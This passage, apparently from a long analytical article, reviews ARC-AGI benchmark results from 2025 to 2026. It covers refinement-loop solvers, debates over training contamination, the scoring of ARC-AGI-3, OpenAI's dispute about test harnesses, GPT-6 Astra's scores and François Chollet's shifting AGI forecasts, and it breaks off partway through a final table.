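ARC Prize also said that new methods were needed to make AI as efficient as people. It had paid its human testers about $17 per puzzle, and guessed that the true cost of human work was $2 to $5 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5's cost was already in that range, though it solved well under half the puzzles. The cost gap that made o3 look extravagant had mostly closed within a year, but a gap in data remained, because a person takes the test with almost no relevant experience, whereas a commercial model may have seen many ARC-style puzzles in training.

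### Refinement loops

*ARC Prize 2025* identifies the refinement loop as the theme of the year. In a refinement loop, a program proposes a solution, checks it against a feedback signal, revises it and repeats. In ARC, the demonstration pairs supply the feedback, because the solver knows the right output for each. In the usual form, described in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), the model receives the input, the expected output and its own output after a failure, then tries again with its weights unchanged.

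Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, gives a clear account of one such loop. He had led the 2024 track for commercial models by having a language model write Python programs. For ARC-AGI-2 he switched to plain English, because the rules had become too awkward to write as code:

1. The model Grok 4 writes 30 candidate instructions for a puzzle.
2. Other copies of the model apply each instruction to the example inputs as if they were the test, and the software scores the results, with partial credit for each correct cell.
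3. If no instruction gets every example right, the five best go back to the model one at a time, with their mistakes marked, and the model revises each.
4. If that fails too, the model sees the five best together and writes five new ones that combine their strengths.

The invented puzzle, in which each example has nine cells, illustrates one cycle. Suppose two of the candidates are "rotate the grid a quarter turn" and "slide every colored cell to the right-hand edge".

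| Instruction | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Slide right | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Revised: move each cell as far from the right edge as it was from the left | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Sliding scores higher, so the model revises it first. In example 3, the upper 3 should have stayed in the middle and the lower 3 should have gone to the left edge, so the model rewrites the instruction to describe a flip. The new instruction gets every example right, so the loop stops and applies it to the test grid.

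Berman's system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, when the best model alone scored 16%, and 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per puzzle. It never tried more than 40 instructions on a puzzle, while Greenblatt's 2024 system had needed about 2,000 programs to score 43%. Most of that difference must come from better guesses by the underlying model. This is some evidence that models had become better at forming new rules, and that the gains didn't come only from more search.

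Other teams built loops around the strongest models. Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at 38 times the cost. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes Land's ensemble, which sends each puzzle to three companies' models, runs the programs they write, and uses additional models to rank the candidates.

These loops have known weaknesses. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) warns that a system that keeps revising its first idea can become anchored to it, and that many rules fit the examples but fail on the test. The software in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses* addresses the first problem by abandoning a rule that is doing particularly badly and looking for patterns afresh. The second problem, which also affected o3, is harder to fix.

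In his year-end post for ARC Prize, Knoop claims that "refinement is intelligence". That can't be right by Chollet's definition, under which a system that gains 23 points at 38 times the cost has not obviously become more intelligent. The January report is more careful, but it treats a chain of thought as a program written in natural language. This broad reading of program synthesis includes every reasoning model.

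### Reasoning only where knowledge reaches

Chollet and his colleagues accepted that models can adapt, but argued that they do so only near what they were trained on. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, current systems can reliably automate a kind of task if their training covered the domain well enough and the task provides feedback on whether an answer is right. Human reasoning, they say, is not tied to knowledge in this way. They expected steady progress wherever somebody was willing to pay for the data and the checking, but considered machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" to be science fiction.

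Knoop had published most of this passage under his own name a month earlier, but Chollet signed the report that repeats it, so it is fair to treat the passage as Chollet's view. By April 2026, the wording had changed from "science fiction" to "well outside our reach" in the foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3.

The report's evidence includes ARC-AGI-2, a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at that year's ICPC, a university programming contest. All three domains have abundant training material and checkable answers, so they fit the claim, but they only show models succeeding where both conditions hold. Supporting the claim also requires cases where models fail because training coverage is missing, and the report offers few.

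Berman's evidence is informal. He says he has more than 100,000 records of models reasoning about ARC puzzles, and that the models will "think" for 20 minutes and then insist that an obviously lopsided object is symmetrical. He calls the areas where this happens "dead reasoning zones". He thinks models learn mathematical logic and coding logic as separate skills instead of learning logic as one general skill. Chollet's position is similar, but Berman expects reinforcement learning to fix the problem by training the general skill directly.

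ARC Prize's own testing partly supports the human half of the comparison. Participants' occupations, mathematical background and programming experience had no clear relationship with their scores on ARC-AGI-2. But human reasoning does depend somewhat on knowledge. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card-selection task, few people choose the right cards when the rule concerns letters and numbers, while most do when a rule of the same form concerns who is old enough to drink. People, like the models, reason better about familiar things, so the difference between them may be one of degree.

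A benchmark of colored grids can test only part of this claim. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that ARC leaves out reasoning about things that can't be observed, such as categories and theories, and that people do this reasoning largely in language. It adds that a model trained on vast amounts of Python has already learned ways of manipulating grids, so prior knowledge comes back in "through the back door".

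### Has the test leaked into the models?

If a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge, the high ARC scores need explaining, because the puzzles were supposed to be unlike anything in the training data. Chollet and his colleagues answered that the models had learned the format. They believed this had happened with both grid benchmarks, by accident or on purpose, and said they could not tell how much it helped.

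The only evidence they have published is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning during an ARC Prize test. The model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC's public website displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but the prompt contained only digits and didn't mention colors or ARC. The model must have recognized the format and recalled the color code. This proves that it had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising after six years of public contests. It doesn't show that Google trained it on large numbers of similar puzzles, let alone that it had seen the hidden ones.

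Beger and colleagues' experiment, which swapped the digits for other symbols, is better evidence because it measures an effect. GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2. A solver that had worked out each rule from scratch should have lost little. But GPT-5.2 kept most of its score, which suggests that familiarity with the notation accounts for a modest part of it. Swapping the symbols does not test for familiarity with the kinds of rules ARC's designers like to write, which is the deeper form of preparation.

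Nobody has measured that for a commercial model, but some contest entrants openly prepare their systems this way and have shown that it works.

### The small specialized solvers

The winner of the 2025 contest, a team from NVIDIA called NVARC, had 12 hours and four modest graphics processors to attempt 240 puzzles. That was too little computing power for long chains of thought, so the team did the hard reasoning beforehand. It used large models to create puzzles by mixing concepts, then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 103,000 that passed checks. During the contest, this model only had to recognize patterns and adjust to each puzzle with brief test-time training. It scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle.

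By Chollet's formula, this is about as little intelligence as a good score can reflect, since the model had practiced on so much similar material. The result also shows how contamination could raise scores. If a small team can generate enough similar material to reach 24% with a small model, a company with a far larger one can presumably score much higher, whether or not it means to.

Other entries used much smaller models with no pretraining on text. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than NVARC's model. It drafts an answer and improves it up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than OpenAI's o1, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters. It starts from random weights for every puzzle, spends about 20 minutes looking for the shortest description of that puzzle, and solves at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1. It scores 4% on ARC-AGI-2,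 which is low enough to be luck.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. The paper compares this with the third-placed contest entry of 2025, but that entry was tested on private puzzles, while AlexNot's developers could look at theirs. Combined with NVARC's system, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. NVARC's own 24% comes from the private set, so the true gain may be smaller.

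The combination modestly supports Chollet's bet on joining neural networks with program search, since the two solved partly different puzzles. But the companies' reasoning models were by then scoring two to three times as high, and nobody outside the companies knows whether those models contain anything like a separate search.

These systems are evidence against treating an ARC score as a measure of general intelligence. The Tiny Recursive Model beat o1 on ARC-AGI-1, but it can't hold a conversation or do arithmetic. Its score reflects a design suited to this kind of puzzle, much as the skill of the chess engines in Chollet's 2019 paper reflects a design suited to chess. A score is good evidence of fluid intelligence only when the system was built for other purposes and had no earlier exposure to such puzzles. Chollet's contamination argument is that commercial models no longer meet the second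 condition.

On the other hand, a network with no knowledge of language or the world solved nearly half of ARC-AGI-1. So the puzzles do test something other than accumulated facts, as Chollet intended. The knowledge that matters for them is a narrow familiarity with grids and rules, which is what "knowledge coverage" would have to mean, at least for ARC.

### What would refute the claim

Chollet's narrower claim may have the same flaw as his 2024 answers to Patel, in which any success could be explained by saying that the model had found a stored template. If "coverage" can be measured only by performance, any success can be attributed to coverage and any failure to a lack of it, so no result can count against the claim.

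The narrower claim can be tested if somebody specifies in advance what the training data covers. Further high scores on ARC-AGI-2 can't settle the question, because the format has been public since 2019. A low score on a new test wouldn't settle it either, since a model may fail because of how the test presents its problems, as models before o3 apparently did with large grids. The cleanest experiment would be to take an open model with publicly searchable training data, remove a whole domain from that data, retrain the model, and test whether it can still reason in that domain from a few examples. I know of no such experiment at the scale of the leading commercial models.

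A more practical test is to give models a new format, with hidden tasks that differ from every public example, before their developers have had time to train on it. The ARC Prize Foundation now says that benchmark designers will have to build their hidden sets this way. The claim that models reason only in areas their knowledge covers would be false if they did about as well as untrained people at first, but would remain plausible if they scored near zero and then improved as companies collected training material. In March 2026, ARC Prize released a benchmark designed to test this.

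## 2026: ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026. The two earlier tests gave a model worked examples of a rule, while the new one puts it in a small video game without instructions. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of such games, all handmade. The best commercial model scored 0.5% at launch. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another. Under the second set, it also needed fewer moves on nearly every level than the typical person who had finished that level.

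### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, but each game allows only some of these actions. After each action, the game shows the new grid and waits for the next move.

Suppose an invented game opens with a red square, a blue bar and a gray outline. The player presses a key, and the red square moves up one cell. Clicking the bar turns it sideways. After a few more moves, the player notices that the square can't pass the bar, guesses that the square has to reach the outline, turns the bar out of the way and moves the square inside. In the next level, the bar turns by itself whenever the square moves.

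The ARC Prize Foundation divides this work into four abilities:

- Exploration means trying actions in order to get information.
- Modeling means turning what one sees into rules that predict what will happen next.
- Goal-setting means working out what counts as winning.
- Planning and execution means choosing a sequence of moves and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

The grid puzzles mainly tested the second ability. Their demonstration pairs supplied all the information, and the goal was always to produce the output grid.

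The foundation also tried to prevent a problem it suspected with the first two tests, that models had practiced on mass-produced puzzles much like the hidden ones. It published only 25 of the games, as a demonstration, and kept 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for the contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and rely on largely different mechanics. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also tested the games with players that moved at random. Apart from the easy first levels, these players were supposed to beat each level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

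The foundation recorded 486 members of the public playing the games in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on the first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game had some players who could solve it. A human panel scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2 in the same weak sense.

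### Scoring by moves

The score depends on how few moves a player needs, which the foundation calls action efficiency. For each level, testers divide a human baseline by the number of moves the AI took, and square the result:

```
level score = (human moves / AI moves)²
```

If the baseline is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, the level score is (10/20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, the score is (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square, the first case would earn 50%, which the foundation thought too generous for a player who takes twice as long as a person. An AI that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level. (The printed formula puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but the foundation's description gives 115%.)

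In practice the 100-move score can't appear on the official leaderboard, because testers stop a run once it has used five times the baseline on a level (50 moves here). The foundation considers the effect negligible, since a player that slow would earn at most 4% for the level. But players must finish each level to reach the next, so stopping a run also seems to forfeit the score for all later levels.

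Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last is worth 5/15. A model that clears the first two levels at the human pace and then gets stuck earns 3/15, or 20%. A model that cleared only the first level of every game at that pace would score about 7% overall. So a score below 1% means a model usually failed even the easy introductory level or finished it very inefficiently.

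Accounts of the human baseline differ. Some early online discussion took it to be the second-fastest player. The foundation's April 2026 paper calls it the "upper-median best human" and clarifies the term with an example. If four or five people finish a level, the baseline is the third fastest. This is the ordinary median, except that the slower of the two middle players is used when the number is even. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared Astra with the median number of moves among players who had completed the level. The score and the Astra analysis therefore use essentially the same baseline.

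People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so the typical person scores below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. That is plausible, because someone who finishes every level but takes 1.4 times as many moves as the baseline scores only 51%, and many people didn't finish.

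### From half a percent to 62.7%

The scores in this table are for the semi-private games. All of them except the last come from ARC Prize's standard software.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok-4.20 | 0.10% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| By July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
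| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

At launch, the leading models did worse than much simpler programs had done in a preview contest the year before. The winner of that contest, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried many of them. It scored 12.58% on three hidden preview games. The comparison is rough because the games were different, but trial and error evidently worked better than the best language models' reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by the next two models, which had done no better.

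These results seemed to strongly support Chollet's view that models reason well only on subjects their training has covered. The same models scored close to zero when the format was new and the hidden games were unlike the public ones. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still called Sol's 7.8% "scandalous", since the games look easy to a person after a little practice.

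OpenAI's staff blamed much of the low score on the way ARC Prize ran the test.

### What a model may remember

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and what it remembers between steps. The foundation chose a bare one for its official scores. It gave the model no tools. Its prompt explained only that the model was playing a game, that the goal was to win, and that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The foundation reasoned that people at the testing center get no help either, and that testing a model with a clever harness measures the intelligence of the harness's designer.

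The foundation had some evidence for this. Researchers at Duke University had used three public games to develop a harness that let a model run code to look things up in its own history. The foundation then tried the harness on the other public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that the gains from such software don't carry over to new games. But the game on which the model improved was not among the researchers' original three, so the gain did carry over once. The result is better evidence that harnesses are unreliable than that they help only on familiar games.

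OpenAI published its objection on July 29. Its staff had noticed two features of ARC Prize's harness:

1. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
2. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see about 43 grids. Some games run to hundreds of moves.

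OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning from step to step and summarize conversations that get too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI's explanation is convincing because neither feature is specific to ARC-AGI-3, though the company had an obvious interest in a higher score and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. Human testers remembered what they had just been thinking, while a model in the standard harness was more like a player who forgets everything after each move and has to rely on notes. Designers might reasonably want to know how well a model copes with that, but it is a different question from whether the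 model can learn a new game.

ARC Prize responded by testing Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The new Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that testers can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize argued that the Standard harness allows a comparison of all companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The organizers also believe a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. ARC Prize said it would publish both scores, with labels, from then on.

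Much of the news coverage mixed the two up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many outlets, TNW included, had set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. According to a comment by intenex on the forum Hacker News, OpenAI's own chart noted that Sol would score around 30% with the company's preferred harness. With that estimate, the comparison looks like this:

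| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness added about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points on the Standard harness and 70 with the memory features. The model mattered more than the harness, so OpenAI's software can't explain the whole jump, and TNW's headline is too strong.

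Memory also affected Astra's scores more than reasoning effort did. On the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings, including the one with extra reasoning turned off. On the Standard harness, scores at the same settings ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% and did not rise steadily with reasoning effort, and the best run cost the least. The weaker runs probably cost more because they took more moves and Astra had to reread the record before each one.

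Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use, while TNW wrote that it relies on documented features that any developer can call. TNW's description fits better with OpenAI's July post, which recommends the same settings to its customers. Both outlets also noted that OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6% in a draft and 99.9% in the published version. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for the Provider Adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% at the "high" setting, so OpenAI probably just switched to its best run. That choice makes Astra look slightly better but doesn't affect the argument.

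### Fewer moves than people

The most important result for Chollet's position is how few moves Astra needed. In the 98.6% run, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and it averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize called this "a material milestone".

The leading models showed what ARC Prize called a more binary pattern: a model either failed to understand a game or, once it did, played it in about as few actions as people. ARC Prize acknowledged that before the launch it had expected action efficiency to continue separating people from machines, because even an AI that solved a game would need to explore far more than a person does. This was still true of brute-force methods.

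Chollet had long argued that machines need vastly more experience than people to learn a skill. Moves are a measure of experience in these games, and a language model had now learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the adults who succeeded at them.

Chollet's formula still allows some doubt, because it also counts experience from training, which the move count omits. Outsiders can't tell how many similar games OpenAI used to train Astra, and every company had known the format since March, or since the 2025 previews. If Astra had played a million generated games in training, its low move count would partly reflect that practice. People also bring a lifetime of experience with objects and rules, but the foundation designed the games to require only the small set of ideas that everyone shares.

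Move counts also leave out computation. On the Provider Adapter, the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished. So Astra was efficient in moves but cost roughly 20 times as much as a person. ARC Prize suggested that a fairer comparison might be the energy a brain uses, which costs a fraction of a cent per game and would make the gap far larger. But the dispute by then was over whether models could learn something new from little experience, not over their cost.

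The narrower skeptical claim predicts that models will score near zero on a new format and improve as companies train for it, and the scores followed that pattern in less than six months. But the near-zero scores are weaker evidence than they seemed in March, because the harness accounts for some of them. And once Astra learned to play, its skill extended to hidden games with different mechanics. Its training "covered" those games only if figuring out unfamiliar games counts as a single domain, and that broad ability is close to what Chollet had said was missing.

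### Astra's notes

On the Standard harness a model must choose what to write down for later, and Astra's notes impressed ARC Prize. In a game with extending and retracting arms, Astra recorded the level, the direction of a rotating hub and the length of each arm in one short line, then listed its planned changes to particular arms in order. In another game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the time, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize had seen earlier models do something similar, but less precisely. It described the notation as an algebraic shorthand that Astra made up as it went, though not a full programming language.

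In a separate test, a research harness called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the movements of patrols. It wrote a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw on the screen. ARC Prize cautioned that human testers had no such tools, so these results measure Astra and its software together.

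Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the same day, called the notes "extraordinarily" vindicating. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and an OpenAI product was now building them. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, and that nobody knew. He expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and thought Astra, like other recent models, would probably do best where a computer can check the answer. He also complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about how Astra worked, and stressed that his post was very tentative.

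Chollet could claim some vindication on similar grounds. He had said since 2019 that solving new problems means building programs for them, and Astra did that in PRO-LONG. But he and Marcus had both doubted that a language model would do this without a different kind of system for the symbolic part. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the same network that read the grids also wrote the notes, as text. The notes support their view that symbolic descriptions are useful, but not that a model needs a separate component to produce them. The Standard harness also encouraged note-taking, since the notes were the only thinking Astra could keep.

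### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a news conference on September 3 that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he said. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but disagreed with Brockman. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format with fixed rules and definite goals. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

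ARC Prize's analysis thanks Chollet for reviewing it before publication, so he presumably accepted its main judgments. According to TNW, his own post about Astra gave the Standard-harness score as 66% instead of 62.7%. He also changed his AGI forecast after the result. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* had reported him saying, after the test's launch, that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward AGI. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in 162 days was rapid, even without the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's description of Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization" is consistent with his statement.

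The ARC Prize Foundation had also said that to beat the test, an AI system would have to match human action efficiency, averaged over all the private games, the first time it played them. Astra did this on the semi-private half, using the Provider Adapter. No commercial model has been tested on the fully private half, which is reserved for the contest.

The point about narrow format is a good one, and other results for Astra support it. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored Astra at 61 on its general index at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had improved a good deal on long office tasks but had got worse at customer support for banks, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. (On the company's revised index of September 7, Astra shared first place.) A model that had become much better at learning in general should have improved more evenly. Chollet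 left open in 2019 whether ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, and the games do not seem to have settled the question.

Goal-setting is a good example, because the games require a player to work out what counts as winning without being told. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2, scored 100% on them in November. But in a review later that month, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems yet had great trouble with "what did the user want me to do". This is one reviewer's judgment, though he said most of the feedback he had seen was also negative. Finding the single winning condition of a small game may have little to do with understanding what a person wants.

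### Scores after Astra

ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores up to November 20, 2026. These are some of them:

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
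| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

It is unclear which harness produced these ARC-AGI-3 scores. Those above 97% probably come from harnesses with the companies' own memory features, since Astra never scored above 63% without them. If so, Google and Anthropic caught up with Astra within ten weeks, which suggests OpenAI had not found anything its rivals lacked.

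The table has no scores between 6% and 97%. That fits ARC Prize's remark that models either understand the games or don't, though a difference in harness could produce the same pattern. Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, far more than the best model of 2025, but made almost no progress in the games. The foundation would presumably attribute the smaller models' success on the grid puzzles to training on similar ones. Another possible explanation for the gap is that keeping track of a long game requires a larger model.

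Since September, the ARC-AGI-3 games have been of little use for comparing the best models. Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about one year on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

### Do the goalposts move?

A poster in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted most of this before any model had scored well. The poster expected language models to do well on ARC-AGI-3, believers to take it as proof that AGI was near, and cynics to list the models' failures. Then "Chollet will say the tech companies figured out how to game the test" and release ARC-AGI-4, and the cycle would go on for 25 years. Another member replied that Chollet had never pretended otherwise, and that the idea was to keep making tests until someone found the best way to measure reasoning.

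The prediction was about half right. Models did well, ARC Prize declined to call them AGI, and it said it was working on its next generation of tests. But ARC Prize did not accuse OpenAI of gaming ARC-AGI-3. It called the result "a major milestone worth celebrating" and published the finding that contradicted its expectation about efficiency.

The foundation's defense is that its target moves by definition. It wants to measure the gap between current AI and human-level general intelligence, and old tests stop showing where that gap is as models improve. Chollet's criterion from December 2024 was that AGI arrives when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so designing new tests is the way to check for it. The foundation also said in advance, each time, that a high score would not prove AGI, which answers the accusation that it changed the rules after losing.

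Critics can still object to how ARC Prize presented the tests. Semafor reported that, according to the foundation, ARC-AGI-3 would warn when true AGI arrived. A test that can warn of AGI's arrival but can't confirm it is hard to interpret, and readers probably expected a 99.9% score to mean more than ARC Prize would grant. The practice also means that no single result can count heavily against Chollet's view that something is missing. Critics can fairly ask him to say before the next test which claims he would give up if a model scored high. He came close to doing that with Patel in June 2024.

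The next test may also make the defense harder to sustain. In September ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. Case and Danger call open-ended innovation the theme of ARC-AGI-4. ARC Prize's results list still had only three benchmarks on November 20. Each test so far has consisted of tasks that an untrained person can do in a few minutes, which made low scores so informative. Few people can produce a real innovation on request in a testing center, and almost nobody can improve an AI system. If ARC-AGI-4 requires such things, a model that fails it will have failed at something most people can't do either.

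## Chollet's AGI forecasts, 2024 to 2026

Chollet has given rough dates for AGI, by his own demanding definition. Between 2024 and 2025 he moved his estimate about four years earlier, and in March 2026 he left it roughly unchanged. After Astra he moved it earlier again, but the available accounts don't specify a new year.

| When | Forecast | Occasion | Reason | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
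| 2024, before o3 | Roughly ten years away | His general position at the time | Language models could not adapt to new problems | About 2034 |
| August 2025 | About five years away | Conversation with Patel | Test-time adaptation had begun to work | About 2030 |
| March 2026 | By 2030 or in the early 2030s | The month ARC-AGI-3 came out | He expected AGI around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or -7 | 2030 to about 2032 |
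| September 2026 | Sooner than he had thought | Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 | Faster progress than he had expected, and Astra's efficiency | Before the March dates |

### From ten years to five

Chollet's forecast went from ten years in 2024 to five years in August 2025. Because about a year had passed, this moved the date by about four years, from 2034 to 2030. If he still held the ten-year view in early 2025, the date moved by closer to five years.

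Chollet credited test-time adaptation for this change, though a common reading is that bigger models won him over. In a talk reported by The Decoder, he argued that making models bigger no longer advanced intelligence, and cited GPT-4.5, a large model that lagged far behind people on ARC. He dated the real progress to 2024, when developers turned to systems that could modify themselves for a new problem. In the abstract for another 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

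The correction has limits, because the systems that adapted were mostly reasoning models. Chollet therefore changed his AGI forecast because of progress with the kind of system he had called an off-ramp a year earlier.

The new date also fits awkwardly with his June 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years, which Afifi-Sabet brought up again in October 2026. The remark gave no date, but combined with the ten-year forecast, it implies that AGI would have arrived between 2024 and 2029 had OpenAI not pushed the field toward language models. He is unlikely to have meant that. OpenAI also introduced reasoning models, which were a large part of why he moved the date four years closer. By his own figures, then, it had made up most of the five years at the low end of his estimated delay.

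TwinMind's *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, an automatic summary of a clip from the 2024 interview, misreports Chollet's answer to Patel about a score of 80% on ARC as a forecast that AGI might arrive within a year. The year in Patel's question was the time allowed for reaching that score. If Chollet had meant that AGI would follow within a year of an 80% score, o3's result would have set the deadline at December 2025.

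### Why March 2026 was not a change

In August 2025, Chollet told Patel that AGI was five years away, which pointed to August 2030. In March 2026, he said it would arrive by 2030 or in the early 2030s. That is the same date with a wider margin, mostly on the late side.

This is a little surprising because the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 16% to about 85% over the same months. Someone who used that benchmark to gauge progress toward AGI would have moved the date earlier. Chollet may not have done so because he and his colleagues suspected that models had trained on similar puzzles.

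The release schedule gives rough dates for his other marker, ARC-AGI-6 or -7. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a digest of posts from Astra's launch, reports that Chollet announced ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027. At one test a year, ARC-AGI-6 would appear in early 2029 and ARC-AGI-7 in early 2030. These dates fit "by 2030", but they fit the early 2030s only if the later tests take longer to build or remain unsolved for a few years.

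Chollet's March forecast of AGI in 2030 or later also seems to have allowed for a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 by early 2027. In the Hacker News discussion that intenex began, a commenter quoted a February post in which Chollet expected models to saturate the new test in "about one year". The best models scored close to zero on it at the time.

### The revision after Astra

Another commenter in that discussion quoted Chollet's reaction to Astra. Chollet recalled saying, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, that a leading model would saturate it in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. He said it had taken six months, so progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated", and that the speed of progress would surprise a lot of people. The quoted text gives no date for AGI.

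Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and that he moved his AGI forecast earlier, but it gives no new year. Second-hand accounts differ on whether he said that progress was twice as fast as expected or that he had halved his estimate of the time left until AGI. His quoted words support only the first, and only for one benchmark.

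The two versions lead to quite different dates. When Astra launched, the March forecast of 2030 to 2032 was 3.3 to 6.3 years away.

| Assumption | AGI would arrive |
|---|---|
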